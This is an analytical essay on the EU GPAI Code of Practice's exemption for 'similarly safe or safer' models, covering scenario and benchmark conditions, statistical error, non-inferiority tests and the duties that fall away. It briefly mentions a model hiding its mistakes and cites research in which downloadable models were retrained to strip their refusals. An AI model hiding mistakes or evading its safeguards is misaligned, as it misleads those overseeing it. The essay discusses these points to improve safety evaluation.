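As with the choice of reference, the company judges each systemic risk separately and compares individual versions of the models. Suppose it offers a new model to the public with strict filters and to approved biologists without them. Even if the public version is similar to the reference, the biologists' version needs its own comparison. GovAI notes that these "trusted access" programmes may materially change a model's biological risk, and that evaluations have covered them less consistently than ordinary releases.

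Appendix 2.2 doesn't specify which version of the reference model to use. A company could choose the most powerful one, with the most tools and computing time, which makes it easier for the new model to score lower. That seems fair if the powerful version was on general sale, but it would be misleading if only a few approved customers ever had access to it.

An invented example shows how the conditions work. A company has put Model A through the full assessment and wants to release two more models. Model B is a smaller, cheaper version of A. Model C is A with computer use and more post-training. Computer use is the ability to operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and post-training refines a model's skills and behaviour after the main phase of training. For now, the scores are assumed to be exact.

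| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning test | 80% | 71% | 81% |
| Virology questions | 60% | 47% | 60% |
| Hacking tasks | 40% | 26% | 55% |
| Dangerous biology requests refused | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Computer use | No | No | Yes |

### New ways for harm to occur

The company has to fully identify the new model's risks and write its scenarios before it can apply the scenario condition. This is the first step of the full assessment, so the company can only save work on later steps.

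METR's example framework includes scenarios for both risks in this example. In the biological scenario, a malicious person with basic knowledge of biology develops a dangerous pathogen with step-by-step guidance from a model. In one of the cyber scenarios, an AI system scouts the networks of a power grid and attacks several substations at once, cutting off power for more than a week.

Model B raises no new scenarios for either risk, because it could do the same things as A, only less well. Model C is harder to judge. A hacker could ask Model A for advice and type in the commands, but Model C could break into a network by itself, and a hacker could run many copies of it at once. This looks like a materially different scenario, so C should fail for cyber offence.

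But if the company had already used METR's power grid scenario for Model A, it could argue that C changes nothing, because an AI system carries out the attack in that scenario anyway. The result depends partly on how the company wrote its scenarios. The Code requires only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate", and a vague scenario, such as "someone uses the model for a cyberattack", fits almost any model. Campos said in 2025 that companies almost never published the scenarios they were worried about, which made it hard for outsiders to criticise their risk thresholds. He expected the Code to make scenario writing more systematic.

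For biological risk, Model C could use its new skill to run design software or order supplies. Whether that makes the scenario materially different depends on what was stopping the malicious person before. If they could already order supplies but kept failing in the laboratory, computer use mainly saves them time. But if the model could split an order among many suppliers to avoid suspicion, the company should treat this as a new scenario.

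If the reference model predates the Code, its developer may never have written scenarios for it. The company then has to write them for the old model as well, or it has nothing to compare. The company also only has to consider what it can reasonably foresee. Campos gives the example of in-context learning, where a model picks up a new task from examples in the user's prompt, which appeared unexpectedly and gave people new ways to misuse models.

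### Scores on two kinds of benchmark

Under the benchmark condition, each of the new model's scores must be lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company can't average the scores, so a lower score in chemistry doesn't make up for a higher one in virology.

Although the benchmarks are light-weight, the company must run them under Measure 3.2, which refers to the standards for rigour and elicitation in Appendix 3. The lighter tests that companies run during training don't have this requirement. A company that asks Model C each question once, with its tools switched off, has probably not met the condition even if the scores are low.

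Model B passes for both risks because all its scores are lower than Model A's. Model C fails for cyber offence because it solves 55% of the hacking tasks, compared with 40% for A. For biological risk, C has the same virology score as A but scores one percentage point higher on general reasoning, so it passes only if the exception for minor increases applies.

The general test makes sense because a model that reasons better might be more useful to someone whose experiment keeps failing, even if it knows no more about viruses. But a large gain in general capabilities can disqualify a model for every risk at once. If Model C had scored 90% on general reasoning, the company would have had trouble using Model A as the reference even for biology. The 2026 model trained without hazardous biology could fail the comparison with Claude Opus 4 for the same reason, whatever its virology score.

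The word "relevant" gives companies some flexibility over which tests to include. They could reasonably leave out a programming test when assessing biological risk, but leaving out a broad test of reasoning would be much harder to justify. Since most updates are meant to make a model better at something, the usefulness of the lighter route depends heavily on how large an increase still counts as minor.

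### The meaning of "minor" and "material"

The exception requires both a minor increase in capability and no material increase in risk. A model with a large capability gain doesn't qualify, even if the company thinks the gain is harmless. A small gain can also disqualify a model if it materially increases risk, which can happen when a task has many steps. If a model completes each of ten steps correctly 90% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task, it succeeds about 35% of the time. At 93% per step, it succeeds about 48% of the time.

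The chapter's glossary defines neither "minor" nor "material". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers a different part of the Code, but its methods of interpretation are useful here too. They are based on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the rule. The EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has a practical effect) also matter.

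In ordinary legal usage, something is material if it is important enough to affect a decision. Measure 7.6 gives further post-training, access to additional tools and more computing power for each answer as examples of material changes to a model. Model C has had more post-training and can use a computer, so the company shouldn't treat it as a routine update. However, Appendix 2.2 is about increases in risk rather than changes in the model, and a model can change a great deal without becoming more useful for making a biological weapon.

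It fits poorly with *effet utile* to call an increase material only if the new model reaches the next risk tier in the company's framework. The company already uses those tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, so the comparison with a reference model would add very little. A model could also become much more dangerous without leaving its tier. A company might still prefer this reading for its predictability, because the company sets the tiers in advance.

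Rough estimates of risk can hide an increase in the same way. Campos gives the example of a company estimating a 1% to 10% chance that someone misuses its model to kill more than a thousand people. He considers estimates like this extremely valuable, but the chance could rise from 2% to 8% without changing the estimate. Few people would call a fourfold increase in that risk immaterial.

The most sensible reading is that an increase in risk is material if it could reasonably change a decision about the model, such as which safeguards it needs or whether outsiders should test it. This fits the ordinary meaning of "material" and the Code's aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Proportionality is a reason not to require a month of testing for a trivial difference. But the chapter's recitals also refer to the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too limited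 for a complete assessment, so a company that is unsure should lean towards treating the increase as material.

On this reading, Model C's extra point in general reasoning is probably minor, and there is no obvious reason it would change a decision about biological risk. The company could ignore it and move on to the last condition.

### Differences that the scores may not show

The last condition covers propensities and safety mitigations as well as capabilities, but only known differences in them. A company that hasn't tested whether its new model hides mistakes may not know of any difference in that behavior. Appendix 2.2 requires the company to include a safety margin when it applies this condition and the benchmark condition, but not when it applies the scenario condition.

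The list of known differences leaves out affordances, such as access to tools and the way a company releases a model. The March draft had ruled out any additional affordances, so a company could argue that the chairs dropped the word deliberately. A good counterargument is that the glossary defines a "similar model" as one assumed to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances, and includes similarly safe or safer models in that definition.

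Affordances also matter under other parts of Appendix 2.2. The company has to consider tools and release methods when it identifies risks, so they can lead to a new scenario. They can also be "other reasonable grounds" for believing that the risk has increased, but this catch-all is worded somewhat more weakly than the condition on capabilities. A known difference in capabilities rules a model out if it *could* foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, while the catch-all requires grounds to believe that the risk *has* materially increased. A model with a new tool may therefore pass if the tool's effects are uncertain, even where a difference in capabilities with equally uncertain effects would rule it out.

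METR's example framework avoids the problem by adding "architectural" and "deployment" differences to the list. A company could do the same voluntarily.

Model C's computer use counts as a capability because the chapter lists the ability to use tools, including computer use, among a model's capabilities. Access to those tools is an affordance. If the company had only connected Model A to a new database, without making the model more capable, it would have had to rely on the scenario condition and the catch-all for that change.

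The company therefore has to consider whether computer use could foreseeably cause a material increase in biological risk. The virology score can't show this if the test has only written questions. The company could give Model C biology tasks, such as planning an experiment with specialist software, with its computer tools switched on, and check whether it does better than A. If it doesn't, and the scenarios are the same, C can reasonably count as similarly safe for biological risk. C still needs the full assessment for cyber offence.

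### When a weaker model is more dangerous

A less capable model can be less safe, so capability scores alone are a poor guide to safety. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) showed why in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They tested four models from 2024 on about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that related to dangerous knowledge but were harmless enough that the models almost never refused to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 did about equally well, answering 70% to 75% correctly.

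The researchers then turned the questions into more openly dangerous requests and kept 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe. o1 complied with 10% to 15% of them, while GPT-4o complied with about 50%. This was a small test, and a skilled user might have gotten around o1's refusals. But a company that looked only at the chemistry scores would have missed a large difference in how readily the two models helped.

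Safeguards matter even more if anyone can download a model's weights. Bowen and colleagues also retrained models from Meta's Llama 3 family, whose weights are downloadable. The retrained models refused far fewer requests but did as well as before on the chemistry questions. A company can watch for misuse and improve its filters when people use a model through its own service, but it can't do either for copies on other people's computers.

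Suppose the company releases Model B's weights publicly but keeps Model A on its own servers, and someone retrains B to answer every question. If B does as well on dangerous questions as on the virology test, it answers 47 out of 100 correctly. Model A refuses 95 of the same questions and, at 60% accuracy, answers three of the other five correctly. An attacker who knew how to jailbreak A would still be better off with A, but most people would get far more help from B.

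Model B should then fail the last condition for biological risk, even though its scores are all lower than A's. Appendix 2.2 mentions safety mitigations, though not the release method, and B's refusals no longer offer much protection once anyone can remove them. Measure 5.1 supports this by requiring safeguards that are robust enough for how the company releases the model. The same reasoning would apply to cyber offence if A's safeguards also block most hacking requests.

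The company may still be able to release B if B fails the comparison. Bowen and colleagues argue that a model with no dangerous capabilities may be safe to publish even if it refuses nothing. A full assessment might show that B's answers are too basic to help anyone make a weapon. The company can't learn this from the comparison, because a score of 47% against A's 60% doesn't show how much help an attacker would need.

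## Benchmark error and the safety margin

A benchmark score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test and partly on chance in how the model answers them. The example of Models A, B and C ignored this and treated scores as exact. Suppose Models A and C both get 60% on 300 virology questions. Model C could still be about five points better at virology, because another equally good set of 300 questions might have shown a gap. A developer has to work out how large the error is before it can say that one score is "lower than or equal to" another "within a negligible margin of error".

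### The error in a score and in a difference

The usual starting point is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on the sample and the score it would get on the whole pool. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is:

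SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model scores 60% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the model's true score is probably between 56% and 64%.

The difference between two scores has a larger error because both scores are uncertain. If the developer tests the two models separately, on different questions, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 3.1 points here. The 95% interval is then about plus or minus 6 points, too wide to distinguish a model that is 5 points better from one that is no better.

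The developer can reduce the error by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one. Models tend to struggle with the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises both scores and has little effect on the difference. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If the models are about equally good and disagree in this way on a share d of the n questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(d/n).

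*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this paired error is usually about as large as the standard error of a single model's score. At a score of 60%, that corresponds to the two models disagreeing on 24% of the questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a similar benefit on a public leaderboard, where pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Closely matched models can disagree less often. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neighbouring entries near the top of SWE-bench Verified typically disagree on about 12% of its 500 programming tasks. A compressed copy of the reference model might disagree with the original on 5% of questions.

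| How the developer tests two models that score about 60% | 95% interval on the difference, 500 questions | Questions needed to rule out a 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | ±6.1 points | 30,000 per model |
| Same questions, 24% disagreement | ±4.3 points | 15,000 |
| Same questions, 12% disagreement | ±3.0 points | 7,400 |
| Same questions, 5% disagreement | ±2.0 points | 3,100 |

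The last column comes from a standard sample-size formula:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × v/0.01²

Here v is the variance of the difference on a single question, which is 0.48 for separate tests and d for paired ones. The figure 1.645 gives a model that is really 1 point better at most a 5% chance of passing, and 0.842 gives a model that hasn't improved an 80% chance.

Many of the harder tests are far smaller than this. Wang notes that leading benchmarks for AI agents often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and that Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100. The formulas above also become unreliable on such small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that with fewer than a few hundred questions, the usual method tends to produce error bars that are much too small. The paper recommends other methods, including Bayesian ones.

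Under Appendix 2.2, the error from choosing the benchmark questions counts as well as the chance variation in the models' answers, even if both models answer the same questions. A developer might object that the appendix only compares scores. But it requires benchmarks that "measure" capabilities, and a score on 300 virology questions matters as evidence of what the model could do with other questions.

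### Two rules for calling scores equal

Once the developer knows the benchmark's error, it needs a rule for deciding whether the new model passes. One possible rule is to pass the model unless there is a statistically significant increase in its score. Under this rule, the developer assumes that the model has not improved unless the scores are strong evidence that it has.

This rule works badly with small tests. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of ways to make AI agents more reliable, calculated that with its 60 tasks per benchmark, a real improvement of 5 percentage points would have been statistically significant only about 8% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would have taken 157 tasks. A developer that used this rule with 60 tasks would therefore pass a model that was 5 points better about 92% of the time.

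Medical researchers use a different rule, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, recommends setting the largest acceptable difference in advance. Researchers then run the trial and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true difference. The drug passes only if the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the limit. EMA's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* also covers trials that compare the risks of two treatments.

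*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes the same test for statistical prediction models, where a developer might accept slightly worse predictions from a simpler model. For the Code, the direction is reversed because the concern is a higher score. The developer assumes that the new model's gain is at least as large as the limit, and has to show otherwise. With a 5% chance of error, the new model passes if:

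measured gain + 1.645 × SE < limit

The next table compares the two rules for models that score about 60%, answer the same questions and disagree on 24% of them. The non-inferiority test has a limit of 2 points.

| Questions | Model 3 points better passes "no significant increase" | Model 3 points better passes non-inferiority test | Equally capable model passes non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
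| 100 | 85% | 3% | 11% |
| 500 | 61% | 2% | 23% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 0.5% | 57% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99% |

Under the first rule, a developer can raise a more capable model's chance of passing from 14% to 85% by cutting the test from 2,000 questions to 100. An equally capable model passes 95% of the time whatever the size of the test, so a larger test doesn't help the developer. Under the second rule, a more capable model rarely passes, and a larger test helps a developer whose model is no more capable.

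With 500 questions, an equally capable model fails the non-inferiority test about three times in four, and the developer then has to do a full assessment of a model that may add no risk. The developer can avoid much of this by using more questions, but someone has to write the extra ones.

### "Negligible" and "sufficiently wide"

The Code doesn't name either rule, but its phrase "within a negligible margin of error" counts against the first. A developer could read the phrase to mean that any difference inside the error bars is acceptable, but the margin has to be negligible, and an error of plus or minus 6 points, or even 4, hardly is.

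The paragraph after the three conditions is stronger evidence, because it requires developers to allow for uncertainty, including "measurement errors", by "incorporating a sufficiently wide safety margin". A noisier test therefore needs a wider margin, which should make it harder to pass, but the "no significant increase" rule makes it easier. The term 1.645 × SE in the non-inferiority test is such a safety margin, because it grows with the error and counts against the new model.

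The standard for evaluations supports the same conclusion. The chapter's glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, lists measuring "statistical significance and statistical power" among the ways to show that a result is accurate. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size. A developer that reports no significant increase without giving the power omits the more useful number. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that a failure to find a difference in their own results "does not establish equivalence or non-inferiority".

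The terms "negligible" and "sufficiently wide" are still in tension. With 500 shared questions and 24% disagreement, the safety margin is 3.6 points. If the developer will tolerate a true gain of at most 1 point, the new model must score at least 2.6 points below the reference to pass. A routine update that is exactly as capable as its predecessor would usually fail, though a smaller, weaker model might pass easily.

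The two phrases are most consistent if they refer to different quantities. The tolerated gain should be negligible, or at most minor, and the safety margin should be wide enough to cover the error in measuring that gain. A developer can satisfy both with a test so precise that even a wide enough margin is small. Without such a test, the developer's model needs a clearly lower score or a full assessment.

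The limit chosen for an acceptable difference can decide whether two scores count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026) tested whether each model solved logic puzzles equally well in English and Korean, and treated differences of up to 10 points as unimportant. Four models had statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points but still counted as equivalent. A 4.8-point difference would not have counted as equivalent under a 2-point limit.

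A developer that has already seen the scores can choose a limit that its model meets. *PRISM* (2026), a study of ways to steer how language models use tools, added a 7-point limit at a reviewer's suggestion after the researchers had seen the main results. The paper discloses this and warns that nobody had shown independently that 7 points was negligible in practice. Appendix 2.2 doesn't require developers to fix their limit before testing, but they should, because readers can learn very little from a limit chosen afterwards.

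The EMA advises justifying limits on both clinical and statistical grounds. For an AI model, the equivalent of the clinical part is deciding how much extra capability would materially increase the risk. A developer can't work that out from the size of its benchmark. A three-point difference may be unimportant on a test of general knowledge but matter a great deal on a test of individual laboratory steps, where small gains compound.

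The safety margin has to cover more than sampling error. Liu and colleagues looked at models that appear on SWE-bench Verified with several scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. The same model's score varied between scaffolds by a median of 15.6 points and by as much as 29.8 points. Even when the model and scaffold had the same names, results submitted on different dates differed by a median of 5.4 points, perhaps because developers had changed the scaffold in between.

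Running both models with the same scaffold helps but doesn't remove the problem. Liu and colleagues found cases where one scaffold was better for one model and worse for another. A developer that tuned its scaffold for the reference model may therefore underestimate the new one. Formulas that calculate error from the number of questions don't include this error.

### Passing every benchmark

The Code requires a model's benchmark scores to be "all" lower than or equal to the reference model's. Taken literally, this is almost impossible for a model that is just as capable as its reference. Such a model has about a 50% probability of scoring the same or lower on each benchmark by chance, so its probability of doing so on all of ten independent benchmarks is about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024).

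The developer therefore needs to allow some tolerance. Suppose each of the ten benchmarks has 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, and the developer accepts scores up to 4.4 points higher. An equally capable model passes all ten about 79% of the time. But a model that is really 4.4 points better at virology and equal on everything else passes about 41% of the time. With 10,000 questions per benchmark, a tolerance of only 1 point would give an equally capable model the same 79% chance.

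The non-inferiority test is safer when a model must pass all the benchmarks. A model that exceeds the limit on one benchmark has at most a 5% chance of passing it, so its chance of passing all ten can't be higher. But the requirement makes passing harder for models that haven't improved. If a model equal to the reference model has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. To bring that overall chance back to 80%, the developer needs a little over twice as many questions in each benchmark.

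Researchers who make many comparisons often apply a correction that requires stronger evidence for each one, because some differences will look significant by chance. This is sensible for a leaderboard. Among the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found significant differences in 194 of 435 pairs without a correction and in 41 with one. But under the "no significant increase" rule, the main danger is missing a real increase, and a developer that applied the correction would find fewer increases the more benchmarks it ran.

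### Repeated runs

Language models usually give somewhat different answers on each run. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, points out that a model's score can vary between runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

A developer can reduce this error by having both models answer each question several times and averaging the results. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With separate tests and one answer per problem, two models' scores have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

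Averaging several answers to each question doesn't remove the error from the choice of questions. In Miller's example of a test with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest gap that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repetition would help much less. Wang found that averaging helps more when the models are closely related. When two versions of a model started from the same point in training, the error from the choice of questions on SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of the error from varying answers. Many releases that a developer would want to treat as similar are related in this way.

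This makes a strict limit more practical than it appears from the first table. If averaging halves the error, as it roughly does on HumanEval, the number of shared questions needed to rule out a 1-point gain falls from 15,000 to about 3,700. Repeated runs take computing time but don't require writing new questions about dangerous biology.

Developers should avoid the simpler remedy of lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Miller warns that this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the error from the choice of questions.

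Repeated runs can also mislead if the developer reports only some of them. Wang's findings imply that the score of a model at 60% on 500 questions typically varies by about 1.5 points between runs. If a developer ran the new model five times and reported only the lowest score, that score would understate the model's average by almost 2 points. To prevent this, the developer should set the number of runs beforehand and report each model's average across all its runs.

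### The choice of benchmarks

The benchmarks a developer chooses determine how small a gain it can detect. In *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected ranges from 0.008 on one benchmark to 0.087 on another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second would probably miss a gain of 0.05 that the first would easily detect.

A benchmark with many questions can still give an imprecise score if many of them are closely related. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a model on school mathematics problems produced from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a spread of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The ordinary error formula did not reflect this increase, and its 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the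 time.

A virology benchmark could have the same weakness if it had ten questions about each of 30 research papers. Miller gives a correction for grouped questions, which tripled the standard error on one reading test. MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, has 12,032 questions, yet Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten were too small for a test of that size to detect reliably. When Kotawala allowed for the grouping of questions by subject, the number rose to six.

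Even a precise benchmark is no use if it tests the wrong things. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities listed in the Code. None of the questions dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A developer could therefore show equal scores on all six benchmarks and know almost nothing about loss of control.

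Those six benchmarks were mostly general, and more specialised tests exist. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a public tool that groups benchmark results by systemic risk. Users can change how the tool combines scores to check whether a conclusion depends on that choice. For Appendix 2.2, a developer should choose its benchmarks before seeing the new model's results, for the same reason it should fix the limit in advance.

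### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models have solved nearly every task in it that they can. SWE-bench Verified is approaching saturation. Liu and colleagues report that, in July 2026, its two leading entries had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. All of the top ten entries had solved the same 285 tasks, and none had solved another 51. Only the remaining 164 tasks could distinguish between any of the ten.

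The tests showed no significant difference between any two adjacent models in the top thirty. On a larger version of the benchmark, with 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores, Liu and colleagues found significant differences in 14 of 23 adjacent pairs. The smaller benchmark had once separated models well, but the top models had come to perform too similarly on its tasks.

Saturation is especially misleading when comparing similar models because it looks like precision. Low disagreement between two models normally makes a test more sensitive, but they will also rarely disagree if the questions are too easy for both, and the formula then gives a small error. Suppose the reference model answers 99% of 500 questions correctly and a new model answers all of them correctly. The new model has gained 1 point, and adding the safety margin of about 0.7 points gives 1.7. It therefore passes a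 non-inferiority test with a 2-point limit, however much better it is at harder problems.

Medical researchers have the same concern about trials that couldn't reveal a difference between two drugs even if there was one. They call a trial's ability to reveal such a difference its assay sensitivity, and RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that EMA planned to cover it in the new guideline. The Code partly addresses this concern by requiring that the light-weight benchmarks be "at least state-of-the-art", which should exclude tests that current models have nearly mastered. A developer could check whether a benchmark can reveal a difference by running a model that it knows to be more capable than the reference. If that model doesn't score clearly higher, equal scores for the new model and the reference are weak evidence that the two are similarly capable.

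Harder tests tend to have few tasks. A developer may have to choose between thousands of questions that both models can answer and 80 demanding tasks, which are too few to reliably detect a gain of 5 points. Running the 80 tasks many times helps, but the result still depends on whether they are typical of what an attacker would need.

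## What the status removes, what remains and who checks the claim

A company that decides its new model is similarly safe or safer can skip up to five duties. Most of these duties let people outside the company test the model or read about its risks. The exemptions, which vary in scope, come from four provisions in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the chapter.

| Duty that falls away | Provision | When it falls away |
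|---|---|---|
| Testing by independent external evaluators before release | Appendix 3.5 | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Measure 3.5 | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| An updated Model Report every six months | Measure 7.6 | Only if the model qualifies on every identified risk |
| A published summary of the Model Report | Measure 10.2 | If the model qualifies, with no mention of how many risks |
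| A published summary of the company's framework | Measure 10.2 | Only if all the company's models qualify |

The exemptions from outside testing apply to each risk separately. Model C from the earlier example could go without outside biology tests, but the company would still have to bring in outside evaluators to test the model's hacking ability.

After release, a company normally gives outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to its chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and to the version with the fewest safeguards. That last version is particularly useful because evaluators learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses most dangerous questions. The company must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. If the model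 is exempt, researchers can still test it as ordinary customers, but its safeguards will be on and the promise not to retaliate may not cover these researchers.

The six-monthly update applies only to a company's most capable models, so a small, cheap version usually doesn't need one. The exemption is more useful for a new flagship that is about as capable as the last one, because each update requires a new full assessment. The reference model may not need these updates either, because the Code also waives them for models that haven't changed since their last report. Both models could then stay on sale for years without a scheduled reassessment. The company must still update a report if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

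The exemption from publishing a summary of the Model Report is less clear. The better reading is that a company can leave out the risks on which the model qualifies but must publish the rest. Measure 10.2 requires publication "insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and a model only ever qualifies with regard to a particular risk. A company could argue that qualifying on one risk is enough, because Measure 7.6 requires the model to qualify "for each identified systemic risk" and Measure 10.2 omits these words. That reading makes little sense, because it would let the company withhold its results on cyber offence if the model was no better at biology.

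Few companies could use the exemption for frameworks. If a company uses one of its own current models as the reference, that model has to qualify too. The exemption therefore mainly suits a company that compares everything it sells with another developer's model.

### The duties that remain

The company still has to do the following for a model that qualifies on every risk:

- Identify the model's systemic risks and write scenarios for them.
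- Model each risk, estimate its probability and severity, and decide whether it is acceptable. Similarity to an acceptable model doesn't replace this decision.
- Put safety mitigations in place and test whether they work, including against people who try to get around them.
- Monitor the model after release, for example through user feedback and reports of misuse.
- Report serious incidents to the AI Office. The company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.
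- Send the AI Office a Model Report.
- Keep detailed records of the evaluations and safeguards for at least 10 years after release.

The company must also justify its use of the exemptions in the Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, it explains how the earlier model meets the conditions for a safe reference and how the new model meets the conditions for similarity. If no outside evaluator took part, Measure 7.4 requires the company to explain why it didn't need one.

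The Code doesn't specify how detailed the justification must be, so a company could write a few sentences for each risk and attach a table of scores. To let someone else check the claim, it would have to identify the exact version of each model, give both sets of scores with their margins of error, state the largest gain it would accept, and list the differences it knew about. Small and medium-sized companies may provide less detail.

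### Whether the company can reduce its own testing

The Code is ambiguous about whether a company can also do less of its own testing. The answer affects the workload more than any of the published summaries does, because a round of evaluations can take a month.

The case for full internal testing starts with Measure 3.2, which requires the company to evaluate the model and contains no exemption for similar models. The drafters wrote explicit exemptions into four other provisions, so they could have added one here. Appendix 3.5 also calls for outside testing "in addition to internal model evaluations", and makes an exception only for the outside testing.

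Two passages in Appendix 2.2 support the case for lighter testing. The first lets a company show similarity with light-weight benchmarks. If the company had to spend a month testing the new model in depth anyway, it would have much better evidence of similarity, and the drafters would have had less reason to mention quick tests. The second refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. The four provisions in the table contain exemptions, so a company could argue that "reduced" must refer to something else, most likely its own testing.

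Neither argument for lighter testing is conclusive. Monitoring after release is part of the full assessment, and it continues in a reduced form when outside evaluators lose their access. "Reduced" could therefore refer to this change, with internal tests staying the same. The benchmarks are also useful even if the company tests the new model thoroughly. A month of testing Model B shows what B can do, but not whether it is more capable than Model A, unless the company has tested A in the same way. Running the same benchmark on both models is an easy way to compare them.

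METR's example framework supports both readings. Its section on similar models allows the imaginary developer to "conduct lighter-touch evaluations" that confirm the model is still within known bounds. But its general section on evaluations has the internal teams test every model and makes an exception only for outside evaluators. METR warns that the framework may not fully adhere to the Code, so the framework is weak evidence of what the Code's drafters meant.

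METR's phrase "lighter-touch" could also mislead companies, because the Code uses it for quick checks during a model's development. Those checks are exempt from the standards that the benchmarks in Appendix 2.2 must meet, so a company that took the phrase in the Code's sense could end up with scores that don't count.

The company still has to evaluate the new model itself, but it can probably do less than it did for the reference model. Measure 3.2 requires methods that are "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk", and the chapter's recitals call for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. Under the recitals, a company can also use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule the risk out. Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for behaviour they didn't expect, so benchmarks alone aren't enough. The company can't simply reuse the reference model's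 results either, because Measure 1.2 only lets it avoid repeating parts of "the model's previous" assessments, which means assessments of the same model.

For Model B, the smaller, cheaper version of A, this might mean running the benchmarks on both models, giving B the hardest laboratory-planning tasks from A's full assessment, and having a biologist spend a few days looking for surprises. If B did no better than A on any of this, another three weeks of testing would probably add little. Model C would need more work because nobody had tested A with computer use.

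This reading also limits how much time the company saves. Outside evaluators can work at the same time as the company's own staff, so leaving them out may not bring the release forward by much if the internal tests still take most of a month. Under the lighter reading, a company could finish in days.

### The separate exemption for security

Commitment 6, which requires companies to protect their models against theft, has a separate exemption that is easy to confuse with the provision for similarly safe or safer models. A model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The Code doesn't give the reason, which is presumably that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

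The downloadable model doesn't have to be safe. It can come from any developer, and nobody needs to have assessed it or sent the AI Office a report on it. The new model's safeguards and propensities don't matter, and the company doesn't have to run particular benchmarks or include a safety margin. But the new model must be inferior to the downloadable one, whereas a similarly safe model may match or even slightly surpass its reference model.

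A model can therefore qualify for one exemption and not the other. If Model A is the most capable model and Model B is only slightly less capable, B may be similarly safe and still need full protection against theft. A model that is less capable than a freely downloadable one could be exempt from Commitment 6 and still need outside testing for biological risk, perhaps because the downloadable model was not a valid reference.

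The Code doesn't settle whether Commitment 6 covers a new model that is worse than a downloadable one at most things but much better at hacking. It refers to "the model's capabilities" as a whole and gives no method for weighing one capability against another. Since a thief would steal this model for its hacking ability, the company should treat it as covered.

### Who could discover a wrong claim

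The company first decides for itself whether its model qualifies, and a wrong decision may go unnoticed for a long time. The Code requires some internal checks. A company can satisfy its rules on responsibility, for example, by having internal auditors report to the board and by choosing an executive who isn't also responsible for research or products to monitor risk management. These people can challenge a claim that a model is similarly safe or safer, but they work for the company that wants to release it.

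The AI Office is the only outside body sure to receive the justification, but at launch it may get only an interim report, with the rest following up to 15 business days later. The interim report has to include the case that the risks are acceptable and explain how the company decided to go ahead, including any input from outside evaluators. The AI Office can therefore probably tell at launch if nobody outside the company tested the model. But the interim report doesn't have to include the justification under Measure 7.3, so the office may have to wait three weeks to find out why. The delay matters more if the company has published the model's weights, because it can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

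Once the full report arrives, the AI Office has quite a lot of information about the model, and it can ask for more output samples than the report contains. The record on the reference model is weaker. If that model came out before the Code, the AI Office may have no report on it and must rely on what the company includes in its justification.

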